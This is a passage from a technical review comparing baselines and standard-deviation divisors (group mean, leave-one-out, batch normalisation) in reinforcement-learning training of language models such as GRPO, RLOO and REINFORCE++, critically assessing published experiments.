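The 16-point gain on the easier puzzles is much larger than the noise reduction can readily explain. Those runs used 8 answers per puzzle, and when Zeng and colleagues measured a fixed model with that many answers, shrinkage lowered the squared error of the gradient by 5.7%, about as much as 6% more answers would. In the GSM8K experiment, raising RLOO's answers from 4 to 8 added only 2 points. Puzzle accuracy may rise abruptly once a model finds a workable method, which would make runs differ a lot by chance. Zeng and colleagues report repeated seeds for the GSM8K comparison but not for these larger runs.

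Another experiment mixed puzzles of different sizes. Shrinkage gained 5.4 points over RLOO when the puzzles were similar in difficulty, 6.2 points with a wider mixture and 3.1 with the widest. The small gain with the widest mixture fits the theory, because the other prompts' mean reward is a less accurate estimate of a particular prompt's expected reward when difficulty varies more.

In four training runs, the variance of the gradient was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with shrinkage than with RLOO. The largest reduction can't come from the baseline alone, because even using each prompt's true expected reward as the baseline would cut the sampling noise by only about $1/G$, or half in groups of 2. The measurements compare two models that already differ, and a model's gradient noise also depends on how often it succeeds and how predictable its answers are.

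Measurements on a fixed model avoid this problem. With 4 answers per prompt and a shrinkage weight of 0.4, the variance fell by 14.7% on a set of logic puzzles and 11.8% on a set of arithmetic puzzles. It fell by only 5.3% on an even mixture of the two, although the two sets had similar success rates. This is plausibly because gradients differ more between prompts in the mixture, and no baseline can remove that part of the noise.

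### The missing test of the group mean against leave-one-out

Nobody seems to have published a training comparison between the group mean and the leave-one-out mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, that changes nothing else. Algebraically, the two runs should match if all groups are the same size and the learning rate is adjusted for the constant factor, unless a separate KL penalty or gradient clipping interferes. Bay and Yearick likewise conclude that, among these methods, only dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective.

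Ahmadian et al. (2024) compared RLOO with PPO and other earlier methods but not with the group mean, so their experiments don't show which mean is better to subtract.

Later comparisons of RLOO with GRPO usually include GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a small test on models that learn to find the right button or field in a screenshot. RLOO averaged 65.7% over three benchmarks and GRPO 65.3%, which the paper calls parity. RLOO was ahead by 0.1 and 1.1 points on two of the benchmarks and behind by 0.2 on the third.

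RLOO beat GRPO in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. The model trained with RLOO also learned to write longer sequences and read more web pages. The baseline is an unlikely cause, because Dr. GRPO, whose advantages are proportional to RLOO's, gave no clear improvement over GRPO in the same study. The paper attributes the gain to RLOO's use of fresh answers for every update, whereas its GRPO runs learned partly from answers generated by an older version of the model. This explanation is reasonable, although the study reached it by elimination.

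A different leave-one-out baseline may do better than either mean. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) weights each of the other answers according to the size of its gradient, to approximate the variance-minimising baseline. At a fixed learning rate, this baseline gave higher accuracy than PPO, ReMax, RLOO and GRPO on all four benchmarks, and the lowest ratio of gradient noise to signal. This suggests that ignoring gradient size, as both means do, makes training somewhat worse.

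### The batch mean against the group mean, without a divisor

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) has the cleanest test of the batch mean on a substantial run. It compares two versions of training that both use 128 answers per update, the same loss and no division by a standard deviation. One version samples a single answer to each of 128 prompts and subtracts the batch mean, while the other samples 4 answers to each of 32 prompts and subtracts the group mean.

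Over 30 paired evaluations on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the batch-mean version led by 0.43 points on average. Over the last seven evaluations, after update 3,000, the group-mean version led by 0.22 points (30.6% against 30.4%). The evaluations repeatedly test the same training runs, so either lead is only weak evidence that one version is better.

The test changes the number of prompts as well as the mean, but anyone training with a fixed budget faces the same choice. The batch mean should give a less noisy gradient when the prompts are similar in difficulty, and the group mean should when they differ widely. A near tie is unsurprising for prompts between those extremes.

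### REINFORCE++'s own comparisons

Hu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for normalising over the batch. The experiments covered in this section compare the basic form of REINFORCE++ with other methods, so both the mean and the divisor differ between the methods compared.

The first experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 general prompts. A reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences supplied the rewards. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard.

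| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 for the baseline | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ matched GRPO while using only one answer per prompt, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that general preference training doesn't need groups. They also emphasise its higher score per token, 0.0561 against GRPO's 0.0544. But ReMax reached 0.0560, so this advantage isn't specific to batch normalisation.

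The choice between the group mean and the leave-one-out mean can't explain the 2.2-point gap between GRPO and RLOO, which is as large as the gap between REINFORCE++ and RLOO. GRPO's divisor might explain it, because with graded rewards the divisor can change the direction of the update even for a single prompt. The gap could also be due to chance, since the table has no error bars.

KL divergence from the starting model also rose faster under GRPO than under REINFORCE++, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that GRPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model. However, REINFORCE++ puts the KL penalty inside the reward, while GRPO uses a separate term with a different estimator, so the faster rise could come from the penalty instead of the normalisation.

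The second experiment tests overfitting by training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and testing on AIME 2025. With one attempt per AIME 2025 question, GRPO scored 0.0 and REINFORCE++ scored 2.5. With 16 attempts, the published scores are 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++.

These figures may mix percentages with fractions. The test has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single evaluation can't give 0.4%. As a fraction, 0.4 is 40%, exactly the score of REINFORCE++. If GRPO's 0.0 is also a fraction, it could have been rounded from anything below 5%, including 2.5%. The two methods may then have done equally well on new questions, and the results would not be evidence of catastrophic overfitting. An average over many evaluations could also produce 0.4%, so the error isn't certain, but the result is too doubtful to rely on heavily.

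In Hu and colleagues' third experiment, on Knights and Knaves puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people, but REINFORCE++ did better on all those with four or more, including eight-person puzzles outside the training range. This is the largest credible difference in these experiments. GRPO's divisor gives hard prompts extra weight, so it is hard to see how the divisor could have made GRPO neglect the harder puzzles.

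A fourth experiment trained a Qwen2.5-Math base model on the MATH dataset. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 19.0%, a difference of less than one of the 30 questions. REINFORCE++ also scored higher on AMC 2023, with 60.5% against 59.2%, but GRPO was ahead on held-out MATH problems, with 73% against 72%. The gaps are small and go in both directions, so they don't favour either method.

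Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics, with GRPO ahead of REINFORCE++ by about 1 point at both 4 and 8 answers. Hu and colleagues' puzzle result may still be real, but testing whether the mean contributed to it would require a run with the batch mean and no divisor.

### When batch normalisation nearly stopped learning

The clearest reported failure of batch-level normalisation is in a retrieval study by Liu, Li and colleagues, whose model rewrote search queries and documents. The table gives their results on a collection of medical documents for two search engines, one that matches words and one that compares meanings. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the quality of the first ten search results.

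| Training | Matching words | Comparing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.374 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.364 | 0.354 |
| Group mean, no divisor | 0.366 | 0.348 |
| Group mean, no divisor, scaled by text type | 0.403 | 0.384 |

Batch normalisation brought almost no improvement with the first search engine and made results worse with the second. Liu, Li and colleagues' own method did much better, but it also scaled the advantages separately for queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents, so that the irrelevant documents, which were more numerous in each batch, didn't dominate training.

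Without the scaling by text type, the undivided group mean did about as badly as batch normalisation, so the study doesn't show that the batch mean caused the failure. The study's argument that query difficulty dominated the advantages is sound as arithmetic, but showing how much this mattered in practice would require a run with batch normalisation and the same scaling.

### Baselines that ignore the average

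If the baseline affects only the noise, even a crude constant should work with enough answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by replacing GRPO's group mean with 0 or 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 gives wrong answers an advantage of zero, so the model learns only by making right answers more likely. With a baseline of 1, right answers have zero advantage instead, and the model learns only by making wrong answers less likely.

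The experiments used 8 or 1,024 science questions for training. They used each set of answers for only one update, so PPO's clipping had no effect. They also removed the division by answer length. Both constants gave about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO.

The constant baselines should have made the gradient much noisier. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the expected squared advantage is $p$ with a baseline of 0 and $1-p$ with a baseline of 1, but only $p(1-p)$ with a perfect baseline. Rahman and colleagues chose questions the model had solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16, in equal numbers at each level of difficulty. Averaged over such questions, the expected squared advantage is 0.5 with either constant and about 0.18 with a perfect baseline. This nearly threefold increase in squared advantage early in training apparently did no visible harm,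 so gradient noise probably didn't limit these runs.

Two details make the test less conclusive. Rahman and colleagues don't state whether they kept GRPO's divisor, which would weight questions differently. They also mention an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which found that learning only from wrong answers helped. That benefit appeared mainly when a question counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, and on mathematics instead of science. Single-attempt accuracy could miss an effect on the variety of a model's answers.

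*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a related test of a GRPO variant that reinforced only above-average answers and ignored the rest. In 80-step runs on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model and two seeds, the variant showed no consistent gain over standard GRPO. The paper concludes that baseline and normalisation choices mattered little at that scale, though such short runs could miss a difference that builds up slowly.

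In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right judgement and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. With the group mean as the baseline, a wrong judgement can receive a positive advantage if the rest of its group did worse. CoRPO prevents this by replacing the group mean with zero whenever the mean is negative.

After training on programming problems, CoRPO scored 65.5% on new programming problems and GRPO scored 67.1%. On mathematics, which neither model had trained on, CoRPO scored 61.7% and GRPO 60.2%. After training on mathematics, CoRPO trailed by a similar margin on mathematics, with 61.5% against 63.0%, but was barely ahead on programming, with 47.2% against 47.0%. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better because it does not reinforce wrong judgements.

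CoRPO's expected update is very close to that of the undivided group mean. With the other answers fixed, raising one answer's reward by 1 raises either baseline by at most $1/G$. In the expected gradient, either baseline therefore shrinks the difference between any two rewards by a fraction between 0 and $1/G$, which is at most 12.5% with the groups of 8 in the CoRPO experiments. Giving the least bad answer in a group a positive advantage isn't an error, because making that answer more likely at the expense of worse ones raises the expected reward. If CoRPO does generalise better, the cause is more likely to be the different noise, or an interaction with clipping or a divisor, than a better average direction.

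## Experiments on which standard deviation to divide by

After subtracting the group mean from each reward, a trainer can divide the result by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither. Only dividing by the group's standard deviation noticeably weights prompts by difficulty and so changes the objective. The largest experiments on mathematics nevertheless found almost no difference between the three options. Smaller experiments found clearer differences, but the best option varied between them.

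### How much the divisor can change

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with rewards of 0 and 1, a mixed group of up to 16 answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 2.1, or 1.5 with 8 answers per group. These are extremes for single groups, and the average effect on a prompt is smaller.

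Dividing by the batch's standard deviation should change training even less than dividing by the group's, because it mainly varies the step size. For right-or-wrong rewards, theory therefore predicts similar training runs with either divisor or with none.

### Large runs on mathematics

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices. In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per step, 16 answers per prompt, and rewards of −1 or 1.

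They first compared all three divisors in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and found similar performance. They chose the batch's standard deviation because they considered it theoretically sound and slightly better. The set-up suited this comparison well because it had no KL penalty and Adam's constant $\epsilon$ was only $10^{-15}$, so the overall size of the advantages hardly mattered.

They then combined their preferred choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. One of these runs replaced the batch's standard deviation with the group's. None tested ScaleRL without a divisor. To compare the runs, they fitted each with the curve

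$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R(C)$ is the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. For ScaleRL itself, the fit gave $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$.

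Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences within 0.02 as noise. The run that divided by the group's standard deviation had a ceiling within 0.02 of ScaleRL's. When they refitted all the curves with a common ceiling, ScaleRL's was the steepest, which suggests that it learned slightly faster. But they could not give a reliable error margin for the steepness, so it is uncertain whether dividing by the batch's standard deviation speeds up learning. For comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first round of experiments.

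The long runs were also less likely to show an effect, because ScaleRL permanently removes any prompt that the model has solved at least 90% of the time. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to both nearly solved and hard prompts, so these runs mainly tested the extra weight on hard ones.

Changing the group size hardly affects ScaleRL's objective, because ScaleRL divides by the batch's standard deviation, but it would affect GRPO's. With the total number of answers fixed, the fitted ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595 for groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. These differences show no trend and are about the size of the error margin.

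*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, similarly compares dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing at all. Each minibatch in these experiments was a full batch. The choice had no significant effect on test performance or on how quickly answers grew longer. Mistral then used the minibatch's standard deviation for all its experiments.

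Wrong answers were shorter under Dr. GRPO probably because it removed the division by answer length, rather than the division by the standard deviation. Magistral's loss does not divide by individual answer length, so its runs differed only in their use of the standard deviation, and answers grew at the same rate with and without that division.

A much smaller experiment also found little effect. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on GSM8K with standard GRPO. With both divisions removed, it reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the gap between those two runs is as large as the apparent gain.

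### Smaller runs that disagree

Ge and colleagues defend GRPO's divisor, the group's standard deviation, on theoretical grounds. In their experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by it worked better than dividing by the batch's standard deviation or not dividing at all. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when standard deviations began to differ more between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three options were statistically indistinguishable.

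In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the group and batch divisors. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. The easy training questions came from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and the hard ones came from DeepMath. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems.

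| Condition | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 0 and 1 | Group mean and divisor, batch mean and divisor, no normalisation | Group mean and divisor best |
| Rewards of −1 and 1 | Batch mean and divisor, against the same method with rewards of 0 and 1 | Large improvement |
| Easy questions | Batch divisor or none | No divisor better |
| Hard questions | Batch divisor or none | Little difference |
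| Easy or hard questions | Group mean with the group's or the batch's divisor | Batch divisor better |

Only the comparison in the last row clearly keeps the group mean and changes nothing but the divisor. It covered the base versions of both models, and Liu, Liu and colleagues report a clear advantage for dividing by the batch's standard deviation. However, their published settings list a single random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

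They suggest that the batch's standard deviation works better because it makes the updates smaller. This is doubtful if the program computes it from the centred rewards, as REINFORCE++ with baseline does. Groups whose rewards are all equal then contribute only zeros, which lowers the divisor. If half the groups have mixed rewards, the typical advantage is 1.4 times larger than under the group's divisor. A divisor computed from the raw rewards would be larger and could make the updates smaller.

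The result for the two reward scales is even harder to explain, because batch normalisation produces the same advantages with either scale. A KL penalty could make the scale matter, but these runs had none. Unless some other part of the program depended on the reward scale, the improvement must be due to chance. It therefore only weakly supports the advice to use rewards of −1 and 1 with batch normalisation.

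A more plausible explanation for the result on easy questions is that the standard deviation of the rewards falls as the model masters its training questions, so dividing by it enlarges the updates. Omitting the division then acts like lowering the learning rate as training succeeds, although Adam should cancel much of a gradual change in scale. On the hard questions, the standard deviation stayed high, so omitting the division made little difference. The text describes this test as using the batch mean, but the formula subtracts the group mean, so it isn't clear which baseline the runs used.

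Liu, Liu and colleagues also combined the group mean, the batch's standard deviation and a loss averaged over tokens in a method called Lite PPO. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the base models. The methods differ in several ways, so this result doesn't show how much the divisor contributed.

### When the trainer cuts off long answers

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also worked better in an experiment on shortening answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens, giving any longer answer a reward of 0. They sampled 16 answers per question and subtracted the group mean in both of the runs they compared.

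Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell throughout training with the group's standard deviation, but with the batch's it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher, with answers of about the same length. The batch divisor alone didn't restore the model's original accuracy, so Liu, Dong and colleagues also loosened the clipping and added dynamic sampling. The final model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% before training, and its average answer length fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230.

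They argue that cutting off answers makes rewards noisier and GRPO's advantages therefore more biased. As evidence, they report an average variance per prompt of 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit and 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so these can't be reward variances. They may be variances of GRPO's standardised advantages, which are 1 in a mixed group and 0 in a silent one. A figure of 0.40 would then mean that 40% of the groups were mixed, which fits the finding that nearly half the groups had no successful answer early in training. In that case, the shorter limit produced more groups to learn from, and the figures are not evidence of greater bias.

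The difference in accuracy may still be real, but it amounts to about one AIME question and comes from one run with each divisor. Averaging over 16 attempts per question does remove some of the noise.

### Tool use

Hu and colleagues tested REINFORCE++ with baseline on mathematics problems that the model could solve by writing and running Python code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and averaged its accuracy over 32 attempts per question. The table gives the results in percent. HMMT and CMIMC are student mathematics competitions.

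| Test | REINFORCE++ with baseline | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.83 | 31.66 | 30.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.18 | 21.87 | 21.66 |
| HMMT 2025 | 17.91 | 16.97 | 15.00 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.95 | 17.70 | 18.43 |
| CMIMC | 25.62 | 24.68 | 23.95 |
| Average | 24.10 | 22.58 | 21.85 |

REINFORCE++ with baseline leads GRPO by 1.5 points on average, but 70% of the combined gap comes from AIME 2025. On the other four tests, its average lead is 0.6 points, and GRPO is ahead on AIME 2024.

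REINFORCE++ with baseline and GRPO subtract the same group mean, so comparing them tests the divisor more directly than Hu and colleagues' other experiments do. However, the two methods also used different KL penalties, and Hu and colleagues describe the estimator in GRPO's penalty as unstable. If they are right, the penalty could account for some or all of the gap.

Xu and Wang compare dividing by the batch's standard deviation with not dividing, in a better-matched experiment. The task was arithmetic puzzles, and the model could use a calculator. RLOO and RLOO++ had the same learning rate, group size, penalties and number of steps, and differed only in that RLOO++ normalised the advantages across the batch and rescaled them. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 new puzzles that each model solved with one attempt and with 16 attempts.

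| Method | Divisor | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 35.8 | 73.7 |
| RLOO | None | 56.6 | 74.0 |
| RLOO++ | Batch's | 56.8 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | Group's | 44.8 | 76.7 |
| DAPO | Group's | 66.0 | 76.6 |

RLOO and RLOO++ performed almost equally with one attempt. With 16 attempts, RLOO solved 3.2 points more, so batch normalisation may have made the model's answers less varied. Xu and Wang report only one result for each method, so the gap could also be due to chance.

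The GRPO result is weak evidence about dividing by the group's standard deviation. That run became unstable, so Xu and Wang tested the model from step 30, whereas the other methods trained for 100 steps. They attribute the instability to using this divisor without removing silent groups, but silent groups have zero advantages and can't add noise through the divisor. The GRPO run also had ten times the KL coefficient and a lower sampling temperature, and it sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens. DAPO used the same divisor and had the best accuracy with one attempt, though it also had dynamic sampling and twice the learning rate.

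*SeeUPO* compares dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's on multi-turn agent tasks. On AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, average accuracy was 63.6% with the batch's and 62.4% with the group's. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, it was 58.0% with the batch's and 58.2% with the group's. When a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, the batch's standard deviation had a larger lead, at 72.9% against 70.1% over both tests.

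### Graded and combined rewards

The divisor can have a much larger effect when rewards have more than two values, because groups' standard deviations can then differ by far more than a factor of 2. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* shows this with simulated control tasks. In most of them, dividing by the group's standard deviation changed GRPO's average score by at most 0.003. In two of these tasks, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations was at most about three times the 5th.

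The exception was a pendulum task with a horizon of 25 steps. The ratio between those percentiles grew from 22 to 657 during training, and the version that divided by the group's standard deviation fell behind. The division gave equal weight to starting positions where the outcome hardly varied and those where the model had the most to learn.

Removing the standard deviation can hurt when training combines two rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. In five runs that divided by the group's standard deviation, accuracy averaged 30.2%, and 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without a divisor, accuracy was 29.3%, and no outputs had the correct format.

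The model without a divisor still improved at making correct calls, so training as a whole hadn't failed. The correctness reward probably varied more than the format reward and dominated the undivided advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences, including those in groups where only the format varies. GDPO deals with the problem more directly by normalising each reward separately before combining them, which raised accuracy to 32.8% and correct formatting to 81%.

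Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one example with two surviving answers and groups of 4, the theory predicts that the favoured answer's probability settles at 0.875 without the divisor and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the divisor reached 0.695. In groups of 8, the predictions are 0.792 without the divisor and 0.713 with it, and the trained model reached 0.717. The divisor makes no difference in groups of 2.

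### The "third-party validation" of REINFORCE++

Hu and colleagues cite three of these studies as independent confirmation that normalising across the batch is better:

- ***Tricks or Traps?*** This study did find that the batch's standard deviation worked better than the group's. But Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, is also one of its authors, so it isn't third-party evidence.
- **ScaleRL.** Hu and colleagues say that this study found batch normalisation slightly superior in both efficiency and final performance. Khatri and colleagues are more guarded. They describe the three options as similar, and their abstract lists normalisation among the details that mainly affect efficiency "without materially shifting the asymptote".
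- **DLER.** Hu and colleagues summarise the result correctly. Jian Hu isn't an author, but six of the authors had worked with him on *ProRL*, an earlier paper on long training runs.

The list also leaves out evidence that doesn't favour the batch's standard deviation. *Magistral*, which appeared before the ScaleRL paper, found no significant difference between the three options.

### What trainers use

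Recent papers differ in which standard deviation they divide by. Ge and colleagues describe GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, as the de facto standard. ScaleRL, Magistral and DLER, all from 2025, subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the batch or minibatch. SeeUPO, from 2026, does the same by default.

Other 2026 projects don't divide at all. CUA-Gym, a system for training agents that operate computers, uses the group mean with no divisor. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also uses undivided advantages for every method it compares, because dividing by the group's standard deviation introduced a further distortion and never closed the gap to the paper's own method.
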